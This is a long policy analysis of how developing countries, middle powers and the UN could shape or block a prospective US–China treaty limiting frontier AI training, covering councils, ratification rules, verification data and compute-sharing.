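The State Department's Pax Silica initiative offers a friendlier route to American technology. Launched in December 2025, it aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Its declaration is not legally binding. Tanner and colleagues report that ten new partners joined in June 2026, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama, bringing the total to 24. India is also a member.

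Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, argues that Pax Silica makes access to computing power conditional on political alignment, and that countries with little capacity now face a "menu of blocs". The first point seems to describe the bargain correctly, but alignment does not guarantee access. Singapore has signed the declaration and still needs licences under the November rule.

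Most governments have not picked a single bloc. Cai and Guan describe countries that copy European data law, rent American cloud services and buy Chinese equipment. India belongs to both Pax Silica and BRICS. Governments can mix blocs this way because the United States and China compete for customers, and those that benefit may be wary of any agreement that reduces the competition.

Washington would also have to explain a change of course. At the June summit, it and 34 other governments signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that G20 innovation ministers, including representatives of China and India, endorsed "pro-innovation policy" in September. A cap on training would be hard to present as a continuation of either position.

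### China's double role

China would be one of the two drafters, but it also presents itself as a champion of the countries left out. In June 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited every country to join a new AI organisation. At the same event, Zhao Haibing, a senior economic official, criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches" to technology.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) followed in July. The Washington Examiner and Tanner and colleagues both count 29 signatories to its founding agreement, about 15% of the UN's members. The Examiner dates the signing in Shanghai to 16 July, while Schoemaker reports that Xi unveiled the organisation on 17 July, when the city's annual AI conference opened, so these were probably separate events. India stayed out because of what The Tribune's essay called "enduring mutual distrust".

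Drafting with Washington could damage China's standing, because China would be writing rules in the sort of closed arrangement that Zhao criticised. What the text says might do more damage than how it was drafted. China's most attractive offer to poorer countries is a supply of capable models that anyone can download. A serious limit on frontier AI would probably restrict such releases, so China would be withdrawing that offer by agreement with the United States.

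China managed to work with the United States while negotiating alongside the G77 in the climate talks of 2014 and 2015. The 2009 Copenhagen talks are a less encouraging precedent, because Sudan, which chaired the G77 that year, denounced an accord that China had helped settle.

Much would depend on when China consulted other Global South governments. It could use WAICO to collect their demands before agreeing on a text with Washington, then secure access to chips, open models below an agreed size, and seats on the governing council. Governments that had asked for those terms would have a reason to defend the treaty. If China won only a veto for itself, they would have reason to think it had changed sides. China made a similar move when it joined the NPT, which it had once denounced, as one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

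### What refusal could achieve

Developing countries could try to block the treaty by voting against it. At a conference of all 193 UN members using the two-thirds rule, 65 votes against would be enough if everyone voted. Africa has 54 of the 193 members and would need only 11 allies. The G77's 134 members could pass amendments by themselves if they agreed, but they rarely would on an issue that divides members such as India and Nauru.

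Washington and Beijing could avoid the vote by bringing a two-party treaty into force and inviting others to accede. Other governments could then join on those terms or stay out. The 65 votes matter only if the two powers want the approval of a wider conference.

Fewer states can gain leverage by hosting data centres, but they gain more of it. Thailand has no frontier developer, but if the White House is right about Kimi K3, the country has already hosted the training of a model near the frontier. A government outside the treaty could host training for any company that wanted to avoid the treaty's limits. Its leverage would weaken over time, because it would need new chips and Washington can refuse to license them. Malaysia has chosen to cooperate so far. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

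Using open-weight models would be easier than hosting. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice for developing countries between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. But Cai and Guan point out that "free to download is emphatically not free to use", because governments still need chips and engineers. Governments also usually cannot inspect the training data. If the US and China cut off new releases, a country relying on downloads would fall further behind each year.

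Several countries could pool their resources. Chatham House points to Brazil's AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and to an African effort to build models in local languages. These projects would reduce dependence on the US and China, though they are far from training a frontier model.

Perhaps half a dozen states with money, markets or large computing sites could therefore pose a real threat by refusing. The Pacific islands could add little beyond their votes.

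### Who gains from fewer accidents?

Supporters of a US–China text can reply that many developing countries would gain more from it than the US or China would. A hospital in Lagos may run the same software as one in Boston but have far fewer people to repair it after an attack by an AI agent. Nigeria also receives almost none of the profits that frontier companies earn by taking such risks. On this view, a government that rejects the treaty because two rich powers wrote it is hurting its own citizens.

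The reply depends on how likely a severe AI accident is and how much damage it would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that continued frontier progress would add 2% a year to a country's income, while a severe accident would cost it half a year's income. A treaty that stopped both would leave the country better off only if the chance of an accident was above 4% a year. For a more fragile country that would lose a full year's income, the threshold would be 2%. Leaders who think the annual risk is 10% will disagree about the treaty with leaders who think it is 0.1%, even if they agree about everything else.

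Some governments in the Global South already take the danger seriously. Kenya and the other signatories of the September call cited the July attack on Hugging Face.

A country does not have to join the treaty to benefit from it. If American and Chinese companies stop dangerous training runs, people in Kenya are safer whether or not Kenya has signed. The risk of accidents therefore gives Kenya a reason to want the treaty to exist, but not much reason to accept inspectors or limits of its own. Washington and Beijing would have to offer members something extra. Early warning of incidents is the obvious candidate, since the channel they plan would warn only each other. But withholding warnings from non-members during a fast-moving attack would make little sense, because infected computers in those countries could spread the damage to members.

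## How could other states be brought in, and who else could draft first?

Few states would join for incident warnings alone. To win wider support, Washington and Beijing would have to give other states some control over the treaty's wording, its governing body or the technology it regulates. They could still write the first draft themselves.

### A negotiating round before the text closes

Most governments had an hour to consider the Copenhagen accord, but they had nearly ten months to seek changes to the NPT and used that time to strengthen the treaty.

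For AI, the United States and China could publish a draft with brackets around every clause they were willing to change. Other governments would have three months to propose amendments, and the two powers would answer each one in writing within 30 days. The deadline would avoid a mistake made in 1967, when Moscow held back replies the two sides had already agreed on.

A government that wins an amendment can defend the treaty at home as partly its own work. Some governments would need technical help to win one. According to Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 118 countries are outside all existing international initiatives on AI governance.

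Negotiating with other states would take time. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a threshold set at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in the first draft would have to fall to 4×10<sup>25</sup> after ten months of talks to cover equally capable models. The United States and China would also risk reopening the deal between them. They could rule out changes to a few core clauses in advance, but if those included the definitions, other governments would have little left to negotiate that mattered to them.

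### Seats on the governing body

Instead of a two-member council, the treaty could create a nine-member one made up of the United States, China and seven states that the other parties elect by region. A decision would need the votes of both powers and at least four of the seven elected states. Either power could therefore block a decision, and any four elected states could block a change that the United States and China had agreed on.

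The Montreal Protocol has a similar rule. If its parties cannot reach consensus on the fund that helps poorer countries comply, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developing countries and the rest, so either group can block it.

A larger council would be slower than one with two members, particularly when a threshold had to change quickly. The United States and China could keep the right to lower the threshold for 30 days without the other members' agreement.

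Inspections need a different rule, because a power with a veto could block inspections of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that one party demands goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. On a council of nine, that would take seven votes, so the United States would need six other members to vote with it to keep inspectors out of a suspected site in Texas. Both powers would give up a lot of control under this rule, but they have already accepted it for chemical weapons, although no party had demanded such an inspection by 2025.

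### Access to permitted AI and computing power

Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, want reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models. Their worry grew after the US government held back Anthropic's Fable 5. A treaty could give them a right to that access rather than only reassurance.

Camelli and de Mooij suggest an access framework with regional hubs, shared computing power, datasets in many languages, and a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme. Because contributions would be voluntary, a country that had accepted limits on training would depend each year on the donors' generosity. The NPT has the same flaw, since it promises help with nuclear energy without specifying amounts.

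A fixed share would be firmer. The United States and China could, for example, set aside 1% of their computing power for other members. By the rough counts used earlier, the two countries hold about 14 million H100 equivalents, so the share would be 140,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that is worth about $2.5 billion a year. If it were divided equally among 100 countries, each would get the use of 1,400 chips, enough to reach the strictest proposed cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about eight days.

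Members would then receive something that outsiders did not. But the US Commerce Department could no longer refuse or cut off a country that met the treaty's conditions, and Congress would have to provide the money. Washington might prefer to offer remote access to American data centres, which would avoid the risk of exported chips being smuggled elsewhere. However, it could switch that access off overnight, which is what the other countries fear. Jointly managed regional hubs would be a reasonable compromise, though inspectors would have more sites to watch.

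### Shared verification data

If only Washington and Beijing saw the inspectors' reports, other parties would have to trust that the two countries were complying. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, by contrast, gives every signatory access to data from roughly 300 monitoring stations, so a small country's scientists can study the same seismic readings as American officials.

An AI treaty could give every party the number and size of declared clusters, the dates of inspections and the inspectors' conclusions. Only a much smaller group would see model weights, code and the details of military sites. Brazil, for example, could tell from the dates whether inspections of American and Chinese data centres had stopped, but it would need more detail to check the inspectors' conclusions.

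A leak becomes more likely as more governments hold the data. A precise list of the world's large data centres would help a saboteur, even though satellites already reveal the biggest. Publishing summaries after a delay would reduce that danger, but a 60-day delay would make them of little use against a six-day training run.

### Who could block entry into force?

A treaty that needed only two ratifications could take effect quickly, but other governments would know that it could do so without them. Requiring more ratifications gives them leverage, and which states must ratify matters more than how many.

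Before the NPT could take effect, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had to ratify it. The 1996 nuclear test ban requires ratification by all 44 states it lists. India objected to being listed, and the treaty has still not taken effect, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a looser requirement of 18 ratifications, including those of at least three of five named countries. It took effect nine months after its adoption.

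An AI treaty could combine these ideas, for example by requiring 40 ratifications to enter into force, including those of the United States, China and any four of six named states: France, India, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Together, the six have a frontier developer, a very large market, much of the chip supply chain and a major computing site.

| States that stay out | Could they block the treaty? |
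|---|---|
| The United States or China | Yes, either one alone |
| One or two of the six | No |
| Three of the six | Yes |
| States on neither list | Only if they keep total ratifications below 40 |

If each named state had a 90% chance of ratifying within two years, and they decided independently, the chance of getting both the United States and China would be 81%. Requiring all eight named states would cut that to 43%. Under the four-of-six rule, the chance would be about 80%, ignoring the need for 40 ratifications in total. On these invented figures, the rule gives the six a collective veto while barely reducing the treaty's chance of getting the ratifications it needs.

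The figures make the formula look better than it is, because governments do not decide independently. France and the Netherlands might both wait for the same ruling from the EU's Court of Justice, and then one more refusal would be enough to block the agreement. Any three of the six could also agree to hold out for concessions.

The United States and China could avoid the delay by provisionally applying the limits to each other, which the law of treaties allows if both agree. But that would weaken the six's bargaining position, since the two powers would already have much of what they wanted from the treaty.

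### Starting somewhere else

All five changes assume that the United States and China produce a draft, which they have not done. Other governments could start drafting without them. The table's ratings of possible starting points are judgements that use the earlier count of ten companies at or near the frontier, of which five are American, four Chinese and one French.

| Who drafts first | Speed | Frontier developers covered | Legal force | Acceptance |
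|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Fast if the two agree | Nine of ten | Binding once both ratify | Weak unless they share control |
| Middle powers | Fast | None, or one with France | Could bind themselves | Strong among themselves, weak in Washington |
| United Nations | Slow if it waits for both powers | All ten if their governments join | None from the Dialogue, though a treaty conference could create it | Widest in principle |
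| Two tracks at once | Moderate | Nine at first, perhaps all ten later | Bilateral text may bind before the wider one | Better than the bilateral text alone |

### Middle powers

On 21 September 2026, Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched an appeal that 22 leaders had signed. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the text and lists the signatories. They came from 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland.

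| Region | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, and the President of the European Commission |
| Asia and the Middle East | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Elsewhere | Australia, Canada |

A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The leaders made three demands:

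- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

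Singapore, the EU and the other nations that called for oversight of frontier AI did not ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out. Their call also has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

Neither the United States nor China signed. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) also lists Britain, France, Japan and India among the absentees. So none of the ten frontier developers was based in a country that signed at the launch. The group still has some leverage, because the Netherlands licenses the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Singapore and the UAE host large computing sites.

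France joined a related effort on 9 November, when President Macron convened governments and companies for the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The companies include three of the ten frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of non-sensitive results.

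These promises are voluntary too. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the areas of consensus, but the official Canadian copy omits the word, a difference that would matter in a treaty.

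Middle powers can write a binding treaty quickly. Canada invited other governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines in October 1996, and 122 states signed it in December 1997, without the United States, China or Russia. Many members have destroyed their stocks. But Estonia, Latvia and Finland, all signatories of the September call, had left the treaty by January 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Middle powers that limited their own AI companies could face the same pressure to leave a treaty if American and Chinese companies remained unrestrained.

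The United States and China are missing from the call, but its sponsors want the new institution to be created by the UN's members, who include both, and they left the appeal open to other leaders. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries. Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison also points to the risk of starting without the major powers, because the United States proposed the IAEA and the Soviet Union helped negotiate its statute.

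Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he proposes enforcing existing European AI law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. This would be faster. Hacking laws might well cover a case like the Hugging Face attack, but they would not stop a dangerous training run that involved no hacking. Governments could enforce existing laws while they negotiate.

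### The United Nations

The UN already has a forum where every government can discuss AI, but not one for negotiating a treaty. The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and all 193 members could attend its first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Camelli and de Mooij describe it as "non-negotiating" by design and say it gets no new money from the UN's regular budget. Tanner and colleagues report that the second session is due in New York in May 2027 and that the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

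The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and a three-year remit. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The panel could therefore tell treaty negotiators what models trained above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can do, but it probably would not recommend that figure as the treaty's threshold. Negotiators who distrust each other's laboratories might still accept its findings as a common starting point.

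UN members split over AI governance in November, when a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution by 79 votes to 57 over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Reports give either 42 or 47 abstentions. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that Russia drafted the resolution and that Brazil, India and China voted for it. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

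At a treaty conference that required two thirds of the votes cast, the draft would have needed 91 of those 136 and fallen twelve short. The vote is only a rough guide to support for a safety treaty. In CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov describes the draft as being about sharing technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI. Some governments that rejected those clauses, or distrusted the sponsor, might still support inspections.

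The UN can produce a treaty quickly if it does not wait for the powers the treaty is meant to restrain. In December 2016 the General Assembly agreed to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted the text the following July. The treaty has legally bound its parties since 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

Camelli and de Mooij argue that only the UN can bring together the governments that regulate AI, the companies that build it and the people it affects. They want the Dialogue to prepare a single roadmap with annexes on topics such as frontier testing and access to computing power. In their view, climate change, migration and health advanced only when governments combined scattered efforts in this way. Their argument is convincing about legitimacy but less so about legal force, since the UN's 2018 migration compact creates no legal duties. Negotiating the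 annexes would also require a forum with a different mandate from the Dialogue's.

Chatham House accepts that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, but thinks it could help other countries settle shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Costa Rica proposed agreeing on a minimum version of these by 2027. This would give treaty drafters definitions that Washington and Beijing had not written alone, but it would not restrict anyone's AI training.

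### Two tracks at once

The United States and China could negotiate their own text while other governments prepared a wider one. The bilateral text would cover matters that mainly concern the two countries, such as notice of large training runs and inspections of each other's data centres. The wider text would cover testing, incident reports and access to technology. Officials from both negotiations would together draft a single annex of definitions for the two texts. Either text could later adopt parts of the other.

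The US–Soviet agreement on chemical weapons and the US–China understandings on climate change and refrigerants worked more like this than like the NPT, because each fed into talks that other governments were already holding.

Drafting the two texts in parallel also saves time. If the bilateral text took 12 months and the wider one 24, drafting them one after the other would take 36 months. Drafting them in parallel would take 24, or 32 if the wider group had to redo a third of its work after seeing what the US and China had agreed.

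The main danger is that the texts conflict. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, gives the best argument for not worrying too much about this. His project examined 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that they were converging on similar aims, including accountability and data protection, despite using different methods. He argues that governments can cooperate if their rules achieve equivalent results, even when the wording differs, and that a dispute in one of the many forums need not stop work in the others.

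The two tracks could differ on procedure, but they would need the same cap on training. One country could require companies to report an incident to a ministry and another to an independent agency, and both would still get the warning. But if one text capped training runs at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the other at 10<sup>27</sup>, a company could use ten times as much compute by moving to a country with the looser limit.

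Either power could also use one track as an excuse to avoid the other. CNews reports that at the UN Security Council in September, the American representative opposed global governance of AI, while China's called for restrictions and close cooperation. Washington could say that its talks with Beijing made a wider treaty unnecessary, and Beijing could say it was waiting for the UN. A deadline for publishing both drafts would make such delays easier to see, though it could not prevent them.

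The wider track also needs a forum. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion whose participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without US–China cooperation on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. The G20 is a smaller option, and its members include the home countries of all ten frontier developers. Libnanews reports that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to put AI at the forefront of his country's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 can move quickly, as it did on commercial hacking, but its commitments are political, not legally binding, and most developing countries have no seat of their own.

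The General Assembly would have to give the Dialogue a new mandate or call a separate conference before every state could help write a binding text. The obvious time to ask for either is the May 2027 session. The November vote suggests that a majority may support a larger UN role. But if the United States and the European Union voted against it again, the negotiations open to all states would begin without the governments responsible for six of the ten frontier developers.
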